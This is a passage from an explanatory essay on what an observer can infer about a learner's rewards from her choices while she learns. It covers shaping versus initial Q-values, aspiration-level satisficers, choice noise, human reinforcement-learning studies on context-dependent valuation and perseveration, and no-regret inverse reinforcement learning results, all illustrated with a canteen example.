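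| What the observer allows | What the move (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) shows | A reward that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| One known step size, 0.3 | The rewards, up to a constant | (7, 5, 0) |
| One unknown positive step size | The rewards, up to a constant and a scale | (14, 10, 0) |
| A positive step size for each dish | Soup and pasta beat the average, salad does not | (5, 7, 0) |
| Any positive-definite step matrix | 0.3 r₁ + 0.1 r₂ is more than 0.4 r₃ | (0, 5, 1) |
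| Any step matrix | The dishes are not all worth the same | (0, 2, 7) |

### What she expected at the start

A learner's initial expectations can also hide part of her reward from an observer. Giles and Chan could distinguish four rewards that differed only by potential-based shaping because their observer knew that the learner's estimates started at zero. An old reinforcement learning result shows what happens when the observer lacks this knowledge.

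Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, considers Q-learning. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, she updates her estimate of the action's value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr)$$

One learner starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the extra shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step. Another starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

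The proof is by induction. Suppose both learners' estimates have changed by the same amounts so far, so the second learner's are still higher by Φ(s) in every state s. At the next step, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update. In the second learner's update, the higher estimate of the next state adds γΦ(s′) and the higher estimate of the current state subtracts Φ(s), so the two updates are again equal.

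Within a state, the second learner's estimates are all higher than the first's by the same amount. If choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as Boltzmann choices do, both learners choose each action with the same probability.

We can check this with the two women who walk to the canteen. One enjoys the walk and values each fruit 4 units less than the other does. An observer could tell them apart when both started from zero. But suppose the woman who doesn't enjoy the walk had expected each fruit to be worth 4 before trying it. After a first banana, she compares 10 for a banana with 4 for a fruit she hasn't tried, while the other woman compares 6 with 0. The difference is 6 for both, so each takes another banana with probability 94%. An observer who doesn't know what the women expected can't tell whether one enjoys the walk or the other started with higher expectations of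 the fruit.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) points out that shaping and starting values have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because the two learners must have the same experiences. This matters to an engineer comparing two training runs, but hardly to the observer. Since the learners start with the same choice probabilities and face the same environment, any given sequence of experiences is equally likely for both, and any record the observer sees supports both explanations equally.

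Wiewiora extends the result to several related learning methods. The learner in Giles and Chan's shaping experiment judged an action by all the rewards that followed it. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s), so the same cancellation works for her. But the result doesn't cover every learner. Someone with a restricted way of representing states may be unable to start with estimates that match Φ. And according to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, some forms of shaping speed up learners who build a model of their environment, so the equivalence doesn't hold for them in general.

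If a Q-learner's starting estimates are unknown, an observer can recover its reward only up to shaping, just as with a demonstrator who has finished learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit for finished learners to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards in situations that never arise also can't be determined. Watching the Q-learner for longer doesn't help, because its starting estimates matter less as it gains experience. The evidence about shaping is in its early behavior, which the starting estimates can explain just as well.

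The observer doesn't need to know her exact starting estimates. Suppose he knows that they were all equal, but not what their value was. Then Φ must be a constant c, and the shaping reward is −(1 − γ)c at every step. In a process that never ends, this adds the same number to all rewards, which is harmless.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an artificial learner on a grid of 625 squares, with a shaping reward based on the squares' true values. The paper found that the learner's starting estimates entirely determined whether it could easily recognise the best actions.

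### What it takes to satisfy her

Some learners don't estimate how much each option is worth. A *satisficer* instead has an *aspiration level*, the payoff she considers good enough. In *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998), she repeats an action if its last payoff was at least her aspiration level, and switches otherwise.

If the observer knows nothing about how her aspiration moves, he can't learn anything about the payoffs from her choices. He can pick any values for bananas and apples, then assume that her aspiration equaled the payoff she had just received whenever she repeated a choice, and was one unit higher whenever she switched. These assumptions explain every recorded choice whatever payoffs he picks, whereas the apple-lover needed a correction of a particular size.

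Aspirations probably follow experience, however. Suppose that after each choice her aspiration H moves part of the way towards the payoff x she received:

$$H_{t+1} = (1-w)\,H_t + w\,x_t, \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

Let option A always pay a and option B always pay b. If she takes B, leaves it for A and then stays at A, A must pay more than B. She left B because b was below H_t. Her new aspiration is a weighted average of H_t and b, so it is still above b. She then stayed at A, so a is at least as high as this new aspiration:

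$$a \ge H_{t+1} > b$$

(If w were exactly 1, her new aspiration would be b, and A would only have to pay at least b.) The observer doesn't need to know w or her starting aspiration, and w can change from day to day. He learns only the order of the payoffs, so if B pays 6, A could pay 7 or 70.

The argument works only if she has switched away from some option, because someone who takes apples every day may just have low aspirations. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study decision makers whose aspiration moves towards the best average payoff they have had so far. Unless that aspiration starts high or is raised from time to time, such a person may forever keep choosing whatever she tried first. So if she switches from bananas to apples and stays with apples, that is better evidence about her taste than years of eating only apples.

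With three options, the details of the aspiration rule matter more. Suppose she starts with an aspiration of 10 and w is one half. Soup gives her 6, so she leaves it and her aspiration falls to 8. Salad gives her 0, so she leaves it and her aspiration falls to 4. Pasta gives her 5 and she stays, although soup was better. The observer can conclude only that pasta is better than salad, the last dish she left. If her aspiration instead moves halfway towards the best average so far, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, it falls to 8 after the soup and to 7 after the salad. She then rejects the pasta as well. With constant payoffs, a satisficer with this kind of rule never settles for a dish worse than one she has left.

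Random payoffs weaken the conclusion. A woman who usually gets 10 from a banana may get a bad one worth 2. If her aspiration was 8 and w is one half, she switches away from bananas and her aspiration drops to 5. An apple worth 7 now satisfies her, and if apples are always worth 7, she never goes back to bananas. The inequality still holds for the two pieces she ate, but not for bananas and apples in general.

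A player may also stay by chance. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) describe players who switch only after a disappointing payoff, with a probability that depends on how disappointing it was. In Cho and Matsui's *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), players compare each payoff with the average of past payoffs, and they don't always switch after a disappointment either. A switch still shows that the payoff fell short of the aspiration, but one more day at A may mean only that the player hasn't switched yet. If a disappointed player switches with at least some fixed positive probability each time, a long stay at A becomes good evidence that A satisfies her.

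### How noisy or curious she is

Boltzmann choice has a problem like the step-size one, because raising β affects choices in the same way as scaling up the rewards. If β can change over time, the change can also look like learning. Suppose a woman has always known that a banana is worth 3 more to her than an apple. If her β rises from 0 to 0.46, she will go from taking bananas half the time to taking them four days in five. And if β can differ between situations, the observer can't compare how much the situations matter to her, because she may care far more about films than about fruit but choose films more carelessly.

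A similar trade-off appears without any model of how people make mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer knows only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best behaviour. If the woman takes an apple one day in five and loses at most 0.6 units a day on average, a banana is worth at most 3 units more to her than an apple. The limit has to be in the same units as the rewards, so Kim and colleagues require all the reward values to sum to one and note that the limits have to change on any other scale.

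An exploration bonus can also stand in for part of the reward. The upper-confidence rule gives a bonus to less familiar options. The learner may be using this bonus to find out which option is best, or she may enjoy things that are new to her, in which case the bonus is part of her reward. The formula and the predicted choices are the same either way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret their own model in two ways. In the model, a person adds up how satisfying an option was each time she chose it. They usually treat these memories as information about how satisfying the option will be next time, but they also suggest that the memories may directly affect how much she enjoys it. In that case, the more often she has chosen an option, the less attractive it becomes if she is easily bored, and the more attractive if she forms habits.

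Nobody would call the bonus a taste in the procedure that tests batteries, but it could well be a taste for variety in someone who tries out genres on a film service. A service that plays her only thrillers spares her some bad evenings if she was looking for her favourite genre, but takes away part of what she enjoys if she likes variety.

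## Has this ambiguity shown up in studies of human learning?

Psychologists who study learning have an advantage over the observer in the canteen because they decide how many points each button gives, such as ten for one and one for another. They still don't know how much the person pressing the buttons values ten points, or what else she gets out of the task.

People get rewards from such tasks besides the payoffs. In three experiments with 132, 171 and 180 participants, *Sensitivity to intrinsic rewards is domain general and related to mental health* found that people liked and wanted some experiences that paid nothing, and chose the cues that led to them, much as they did with money. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, participants aimed for pictures that meant nothing to them at first, and came to prefer those pictures to others. An experimenter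 who knows the payoffs may therefore not know all the rewards, so a strange pattern of choices may come from an unusual learning rule or from a reward that the experimenter left out.

### Preferring the option that pays less

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalyses an experiment in which Bavard and colleagues had 800 people choose between symbols in four fixed pairs. One symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win brought ten points in two of the pairs and one point in the other two. After 120 choices, the experimenters rearranged the pairs. The worse symbol from a ten-point pair, which yielded 2.5 points on average, now appeared next to the better symbol from a one-point pair, which averaged 0.75. Participants chose the symbol with the higher average only 42% of the time.

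Bavard, Palminteri and colleagues explain such choices by the learning rule. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), they argue that people judge payoffs relative to the others on offer in the same setting. The simplest version rescales each payoff r to the local range:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

A win then counts as 1 in every pair, whether it brings ten points or one. The learner values the two symbols at 0.25 and 0.75 and picks the second, which gives fewer points on average. She wants points, but her learning rule does not record how many each symbol gives.

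Molinaro and Collins change the reward instead. They propose that people also reward themselves for getting the best result available:

$$r^{*} = \omega\, g + (1-\omega)\, r$$

Here g is a fixed amount if she reached that goal and zero if she didn't, and ω is the weight she gives it. The rest of the learning rule is standard. They assume that reaching the goal is worth as much as the largest payoff, which is ten points here, and the average ω in these data was 0.56. A one-point win is then worth 0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 1, or about 6. The symbol that wins one point 75% of the time is therefore worth 4.5 on average, and the one that wins ten points 25% of the time is worth 2.5. She makes the same choice as before, but now because she values reaching the goal as well as earning points.

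Molinaro and Collins fitted both models, and some others, to three older datasets and one from their own experiment. The table shows the share of participants that the fitting procedure assigned to each of the two models.

| Data | Participants | Goal reward | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavard and colleagues, ten-point and one-point pairs | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Bavard and colleagues, gains and losses | 60 | 45% | 52% |
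| Gold and colleagues, gains and losses | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| Molinaro and Collins, new experiment | 50 | 83% | 9% |

The older data do not settle the matter. Bavard and colleagues explained the choices of the 60 participants in the second row with a mixture of rescaled and raw payoffs. Molinaro and Collins point out that this mixture is mathematically equivalent to their own model in this task. The two explanations therefore differ here only in how they describe what the person is doing, and the choices can hardly show which is right.

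Their new experiment used two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants sometimes saw all three symbols of a set and sometimes only two. The middle symbol appeared with only the worst symbol in 20 trials for one set, and with only the best in 20 trials for the other. Both sets have the same range, so rescaling gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. The goal model predicts a preference for the middle symbol that was sometimes the best on offer. When the two middle symbols appeared together, participants chose that one 76% of the time. They also rated it at 56 points and the other at 39. Another 55 participants showed the same preference.

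This result counts against rescaling only if the "local range" covers all three symbols in a set. If people rescale within each pair on the screen, the middle symbol is worth 1 next to the worst and 0 next to the best, and rescaling predicts the same preference as the goal model. Molinaro and Collins tried to discourage this by repeating the experiment with the unavailable symbol and its payoff still visible. They got the same result but could not check which range participants used.

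A similar problem had come up over how people rescale payoffs. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that earlier experiments were poorly suited to telling whether people divide payoffs by the local range or by the total on offer. Results from a task that varied both the number of options and their range ruled out division by the total.

*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) explains context-dependent choices by a tendency to repeat past choices, without rescaling or goals. Suppose one symbol wins 70% of the time and appears next to one that wins 50%, while another 70% symbol appears next to one that wins only 20%. People choose the second 70% symbol more often because it is easier to see that it is the better of its pair. If choosing something makes people more likely to choose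 it again, they will later prefer that symbol to the other 70% symbol. Wagner and colleagues tested 351 people on nine tasks and reanalysed data from another 350. People favoured the options they had chosen more often and also rated them higher. A model combining ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices fitted the data better than rescaling or the goal model. It also doesn't require the learner to know what the other options would have yielded.

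Repetition could also explain the main result of Molinaro and Collins's experiment, which Wagner and colleagues did not reanalyse. Participants had more practice choosing the favoured middle symbol, because it was the right choice in 20 trials and the other middle symbol never was. To separate a goal reward from repetition, an experiment would have to vary how often an option is the best on offer without varying how often people choose it.

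### Learning more from good results, or repeating choices

People repeat their choices more often than the results would lead us to expect. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) name two processes that could explain this. One is unequal learning, in which a person adjusts her estimate of an option's value more after a good result than after a bad one. The other is a habit of repeating past choices regardless of their results.

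Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and someone whose estimates all start at zero takes the same option twice, winning and then losing. With unequal learning, she moves her estimate half the way towards a good result but only a fifth of the way towards a bad one. Her estimate ends at 0.2, so she still prefers this option to one she hasn't tried. If she had moved half the way both times, her estimate would have ended at −0.25, but a repetition bonus of 0.45 would have made her just as likely to choose the option again.

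A different reward can have a similar effect. Suppose she learns equally from wins and losses, but a loss feels like only −0.4 to her.

| Results | Unequal learning | Equal learning, milder losses | Equal learning | Bonus needed to match unequal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win, win | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| loss, win | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| win, loss | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
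| loss, loss | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.75 | 0.39 |

The explanations differ slightly. A real repetition bonus would be the same in every row, because she has chosen the option twice in each. With equal learning, an earlier win rather than a loss raises her estimate by the same amount whatever came next, by 0.5 in the ordinary case and 0.35 if losses feel milder. With unequal learning, it adds 0.35 if a win followed and 0.56 if a loss did. In 2018, Katahira proposed looking for this pattern directly in people's choices. He also showed that fitting a model without repetition to people who merely repeat their choices will make them appear to learn unequally.

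Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, fitted a hybrid model that allows for both processes. Their 143 participants seemed to learn more from good results than from bad ones, but this difference vanished when the model included a repetition bonus that built up over several past choices. A bonus that depended only on the latest choice did not remove it. In an older dataset from Palminteri and colleagues, the difference vanished when participants saw only the result of their own choice, and shrank when they also saw the result of the other option. In data from Niv and colleagues, a difference remained, but the 16 participants learned more from disappointments and showed almost no tendency to repeat choices.

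Palminteri answered with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covers nine experiments and 363 people. When the model included a tendency to repeat past choices, the difference between the learning rates was smaller, but it remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data.

The hybrid model itself may be misleading, however. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learn equally from good and bad results and repeat their choices as much as real participants seem to. The hybrid model still indicated unequal learning in simulations of nearly all ten experiments they examined. In one common task, the error disappeared only after about 7,000 choices, while most experiments record 200 to 400. When the better option stayed the same throughout, Katahira's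 pattern also appeared in simulated people who tended to repeat choices, probably because their choices depend on more than the last two results.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compare the unequal learning found in real participants with the amount that repetition alone would produce in the model's estimates. By this standard, five of the ten experiments show a real difference, as do all ten combined. The comparison assumes that repetition comes from a bonus that doesn't depend on results and fades at a steady rate. All these models also treat the payoffs as the rewards.

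They propose a new experiment that would separate the two more directly. It has two pairs of options, one giving 2 points on average and the other giving 1. In each pair, one option's payoff varies a lot and the other's varies little. People first learn by choosing between an option from the better pair and one from the worse pair, and then choose between two options with the same average. In their simulations, someone who learns more from results that confirm her choice prefers the variable option in the better pair and the steady option in the worse pair. Someone who only tends to repeat her past choices has no preference, because she has chosen both options in each pair about equally often.

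This would rule out repetition as an explanation, and also a simple liking for risk, since that would favour the variable option in both pairs. But it would not rule out every other reward. Someone who especially enjoys very high payoffs and especially dislikes very low ones would have the same two preferences even if she learned equally from every outcome.

### Memory and habit in place of reward learning

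Collins, who proposed the goal model with Molinaro, has since questioned whether much of what looks like gradual learning from reward actually is. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analyses seven datasets with 594 participants. The participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, two to six pictures at a time, and saw after each press whether they were right.

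Because two of the three keys are wrong, Collins could check whether people avoid mistakes they have already made. They did when there were few pictures, but with six pictures, participants in four of the five datasets that tested that many were about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make a new one. In two datasets, people learning large sets even came to favour their old mistakes. This is hard to explain if a slow learning process lowers a key's value each time it turns out to be wrong.

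Collins's model combines a working memory that learns at once but holds little with a slow process that builds up a strength H for each key:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(s - H)$$

After a right answer, s is 1. Ordinary reward learning would set s to 0 after a wrong answer, but the data fit best with s at 1 there too. The same equation could mean either that people find being wrong as rewarding as being right, or that the slow process ignores results and only tracks which keys people press.

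Collins calls the slow process a habit, which is surely the more believable reading. With few pictures, the same people avoid their mistakes, so they presumably don't enjoy making them. But this reasoning assumes that a person has a single reward, which both processes should serve. The slow process alone gives no evidence of what the person wants because, like the indifferent rule, it would work the same way under any reward. It still ends up favouring the right keys, since working memory picks them more often and the habit comes to repeat those choices. Collins's simulations show that with only two options, the result looks much like ordinary reward learning.

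Collins does not rule out that people also learn slowly from reward. A model with all three processes fits worse overall but can reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Other evidence is mixed. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examines people choosing among four options that pay between 1 and 100 points. Their estimate for the option they had just chosen behaved like a memory of its latest payoff, with no gradual averaging. But *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* discusses evidence that people credit rewards to features of their actions that they know are irrelevant, such as location, and a habit unaffected by results would not produce this behavior.

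One of Collins's datasets also shows how little one can infer about the rewards from the payoffs alone. In half of the rounds, the 30 participants gained a point for a right answer and got nothing for a wrong one. In the other half, they lost a point for a wrong answer and got nothing for a right one. They behaved the same in both kinds of round, although a payoff of zero followed a wrong answer in one and a right answer in the other.

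## What follows if the learner is only known to end up choosing well?

An observer who doubts every specific account of how the woman in the canteen learns may still assume that she ends up choosing well. Suppose she takes bananas more and more often until she hardly ever takes an apple. If she is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per day goes to zero, bananas must be at least as good as apples for her. An apple-lover who made the same choices would keep losing almost 3 units a day, so the assumption rules out an apple-lover with any learning rule. The assumption is still normative, because the woman's choices cannot confirm it.

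Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what else follows in a model where the rewards never change. Repeated auctions don't fit this model, because a bidder's payoffs each day depend on what the others bid.

If we know only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, we can't infer anything about her rewards from a finite record of her choices, since she could always start choosing well later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that her total regret over T days is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If the bound is 5√T, for example, she can lose at most 500 units in 10,000 days. If she took bananas on at least half of those days, and bananas were worse than apples by Δ, she lost at least 5,000Δ. So bananas are either at least as good as apples or worse by at most 0.1 units.

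### Three ways for the observer to be wrong

In this model the observer names a reward every day before he sees what she takes. He succeeds if his total error over T days grows more slowly than T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the error in three ways:

- how much she would lose by taking the action that his reward ranks first
- how far the Boltzmann choice probabilities implied by his reward are from those implied by hers
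- how far his reward is from hers, for instance in the largest error for any action

Suppose a banana is worth 10 to her and an apple 7, and he estimates 9 and 8. He correctly ranks the banana first, so his error on the first measure is zero. With β at 0.46, his estimates imply that she takes a banana 61% of the time, while her actual rewards imply 80%. His estimate for each fruit is also off by 1 unit.

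Here is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues establish when there is only one state:

| What the observer wants to get right | No-regret learner | Learner who approaches Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Total error at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The rewards themselves | Impossible in general | Possible if he knows β |

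### Copying her last choice

To get the best action right, the observer only has to copy. Each day he gives a reward of 1 to whatever she took the day before and 0 to everything else. Write R for her true reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a* for her best action, and a₀ for an arbitrary guess on the first day. His total error is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R(a^*) - R(a_{t-1})\bigr) \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R(a^*) - R(a_t)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 + f(T)$$

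Suppose a canteen manager serves a diner whatever the diner chose the day before. The manager's loss each day then equals the diner's loss on the previous day. On the first day the manager has to guess, which loses at most 1. The manager's total regret is therefore at most 1 plus the diner's total regret through the previous day.

The observer learns nothing about her reward by doing this. His 1 and 0 closely resemble R_π, the degenerate reward under which she wants exactly what she does. Copying her serves her well only because we have already assumed that what she does is good for her.

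With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and say that the same proof applies. That bound seems too low if a mistake can be permanent. Suppose she has to join one of two canteens on her first day and can never switch. One is worth 1 a day and the other nothing, and by luck she joins the good one, so she has no regret. The observer had to name a reward before she chose. If he guessed wrong, anyone following his predictions is stuck in the bad canteen and loses about T units, but the bound is only 3, because the entrance and the two canteens are the only states.

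### Why the strength of her preference stays hidden

A learner who takes the same action every day is enough to prove the impossibility results. Suppose she chooses between a banana and an apple each day and always takes the banana. She has no regret if a banana is worth 1 and an apple 0, if both are worth ½, or under any other reward that makes a banana worth at least as much as an apple.

Call the first two rewards R₁ and R₂. The record is the same under both, so the observer names the same R_t each day whichever is true. By the triangle inequality, his distances from R₁ and R₂ add up to at least the distance between them. Over T days, at least one of the two totals is therefore large:

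$$\max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert R_t - R_i\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}\,\lVert R_1 - R_2\rVert$$

With ordinary straight-line distance, R₁ and R₂ are about 0.71 apart, so under one of them his error averages at least 0.35 a day indefinitely. He has the same problem with choice probabilities. At any fixed β above zero, R₁ implies that she is more likely to choose bananas and R₂ implies that she chooses either option with equal probability, so he cannot be close to both.

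One might object that this woman was just lucky. She never tried an apple, and would have done badly if apples had been better, so she hardly counts as a learner. We could instead require the learner to do well whatever the rewards are.

Guo and colleagues show that this isn't enough either. Their counterexample is *explore-then-commit*, the rule of the learner who picked at random for a fixed 100 of 1,000 days and then stuck with whatever did best. Over T days, the random period grows only like T^{2/3}. If apples are 3 units worse, she takes about 50 of them while exploring and loses 150 units, or 0.15 a day. Over a million days she would explore for 10,000 and lose 0.015 a day. Her average loss goes to zero on every problem of this kind, but the observer can't infer anything about the gap from the length of her random period. Guo and colleagues conclude that he can estimate rewards only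 if the size of the gaps affects how the learner behaves.

Many good algorithms do respond to the gaps. They try an inferior option roughly log T/Δ² times, where Δ is how much worse it is, so a count of tries might seem to reveal the gap without any knowledge of the algorithm. If n_i is the number of times the learner tried option i, the natural estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i = C_0\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n_i}}$$

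for some constant C₀. The trouble is in the word "roughly". Suppose one learner tries apples 2 log T/Δ² times and another tries them 8 log T/Δ² times. With C₀ = √2, the observer gets the gap right for the one who tries apples less and gets half the true gap for the other. The log T cancels, so a longer record leaves him just as wrong. According to Guo and colleagues the multiplier can also differ from option to option, in which case he can't even trust the ratio of two gaps. Their own estimators work because the observer knows the margin at which the learner gives up on an option.

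The method of Petriconi and colleagues needs only a roughly correct formula for the learner's algorithm, which is less than knowing the algorithm exactly but more than knowing only its results. But a learner who ends up choosing well also stops giving evidence. In Petriconi and colleagues' simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, the share of rounds the observer could use fell towards zero as the learners settled.

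### A learner who never stops making mistakes

The other learner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper keeps giving evidence about her rewards. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and her estimates approach her true rewards fast enough that their errors add up to at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The observer knows β, which never changes. He also knows the sum of the rewards, which determines the additive constant that her behaviour cannot reveal.

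If p_t(a) is the share of days so far on which she took action a, his estimate is

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b}\log p_t(b)\right) + \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

where k is the number of actions and σ is the known sum. For two fruits, the gap is again the logarithm of the odds divided by β.

Suppose the woman takes bananas on 65% of her first 60 days, while she is still learning, and on 80% of days from then on. With β at 0.46 and a true gap of 3, the observer's estimate develops like this:

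| Days observed | Share of bananas so far | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65% | 1.3 |
| 600 | 78.5% | 2.8 |
| 6,000 | 79.9% | 3.0 |

He uses only the shares, so shuffling the days within each period would not change his answers. Her early choices pull the estimate away from the truth, but he eventually recovers the gap because 60 days hardly count among 6,000. If he knew when she had settled, he would do better to discard the learning period. So although the theorem is about learners, he identifies the reward from the behaviour that learning leads to, whereas Giles and Chan's observer got his evidence from the learning itself.

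The bound on his error shows both parts. With probability at least 1 − ε, and from the day on which she has tried every action,

$$\max_a |R_t(a) - R(a)| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k(T-1)/\varepsilon)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\cdot\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

The square root comes from estimating probabilities from a finite number of choices. The term with f is the error that her learning period adds to his estimate. If f grows like √t, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√t, apart from a logarithm.

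The number κ_t is the smallest probability that either her final policy or the observed shares assign to any action, and it can make the bound very loose. In the canteen it is about 0.2. After 6,000 days, with ε at 5%, the sampling part of the bound alone is about 1.4 units, while an observer who assumed that both fruits were worth 8.5 would be off by 1.5. The estimate is usually far more accurate than the bound implies, because the bound has to hold on every day at once. The typical sampling error in the gap is about 0.07. But κ_t shrinks exponentially as the gaps grow. If the canteen also served something 20 units worse than a banana, she would take it about once in 10,000 days, and the bound would be useless for most of a lifetime.

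This learner isn't a no-regret learner, because she never stops taking an apple one day in five. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that a fixed β keeps every action's probability above zero, so the observer can keep learning how she values each one. He can measure her preference because she still chooses the apple some of the time.

The assumption that her estimates approach the truth also matters a good deal. It excludes the apple-lover who corrects her enjoyment, because her estimates stay wrong by 3 units for each fruit.

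With several states, the method recovers action values, but the observer has to know their sum in each state. This assumption removes the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues found for a settled agent in a single environment. The bound for this case also gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits, so the observer can be badly wrong about those.

The table lists the rewards as recoverable and the two easier targets as conjectures, but the theorem already covers the easier targets under its own conditions. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjecture is that the total error in choice probabilities stays below a constant times β√(kT), with no penalty for rare actions and no need to wait until the learner has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their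 results carry over to random rewards.

### Limits on how much she loses

We can infer more from a budget when a no-regret learner does take some apples. If she took 100 of them in 10,000 days and lost at most 500 units in total, an apple is at most 5 units worse than a banana.

Kim and colleagues build a whole method on inequalities of this kind. Their demonstrators share a reward r, and ε_k is the observer's upper limit on what demonstrator k loses per step. In a single state, if p_k(b) is the share of the time that this demonstrator takes action b, the limit says that

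$$r(a) - \sum_b p_k(b)\, r(b) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every action } a$$

These inequalities are linear in the rewards. They remain linear with several states, where the shares become discounted shares of time spent on each action in each state. The observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's inequalities, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it.

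Suppose one colleague takes bananas and apples equally often and loses at most 1 unit a day, while another takes bananas and pears equally often and loses at most 2. If bananas are the best fruit, we need both colleagues' records to conclude that apples are at most 2 units worse and pears at most 4.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) had earlier combined such limits with a demonstrator known to be optimal. In its two-action example, the optimal expert shows which action is better, and the weaker expert puts an upper limit on the difference between them. Kim and colleagues do not use an optimal expert.

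They also give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to help. In their convention, all rewards are non-negative and add up to one. If everyone so far has taken only bananas and apples, a reward of ½ for each of these and 0 for pears fits perfectly, because nobody loses anything under it. A new demonstrator who takes pears 40% of the time would lose 0.2 under this reward. If her declared limit is below 0.2, the observer can discard this reward.

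The observer can never rule out the reward that values everything equally, because nobody loses anything under it. Upper limits on loss can limit how strong a preference might be, but they can't show that the preference exists. Kim and colleagues' recovery theorems are consistent with this, since they concern recovering the set of all rewards that make the truly best behaviour optimal, which includes the constant reward. To pick a single reward, Kim and colleagues look for the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline, such as choosing at random, which they assume is much worse.

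Under those assumptions, the method can do well with poor demonstrators. In a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The inferred reward assigned the truly best behaviour a loss of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one model of noisy choice to all the data, the loss hardly fell, from 0.564 to 0.550.

The observer could treat the stages of one woman's learning as different demonstrators only if her reward stayed the same throughout and each stage was steady enough for him to estimate her shares. He would also need a limit on her average daily loss in each stage, and a total budget gives useful limits only for long stages. With a budget of 5√T, she could lose up to 500 units over 10,000 days. All of that loss could fall in the last 100 days, so the limit for those days is 5 units a day. For the last 5,000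 days, the limit is 0.1 units a day.

The limits also have to be true. If the observer assumes that she lost at most 0.3 units a day when she really lost 0.6, he may rule out her actual reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. An engineer training a system may have a score to check against, but someone trying to find out what a colleague wants usually doesn't, so the limit becomes one more normative assumption.

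### When the bananas run out

How much the missing information matters depends on what the observer wants to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring this by the smallest worst-case loss the observer can achieve across the remaining rewards.

Suppose the canteen serves bananas, apples and pears, each worth between 0 and 10 to the woman, and that after a short trial she takes a banana every day. The manager assumes that she has no regret. He serves bananas whenever he can get them, and his guaranteed loss is zero, even though he doesn't know what the other fruits are worth to her.

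Then the supplier runs out of bananas, and he has to choose between apples and pears. Her rewards for bananas, apples and pears may be 10, 10 and 0, or 10, 0 and 10. Whichever fruit he picks, she may lose 10 units a day compared with the other. The best he can do is toss a coin, which halves the worst-case expected loss, as it did when he didn't know whether she liked apples or bananas. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise say that finding the best action may not be much use in practice, and that one may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

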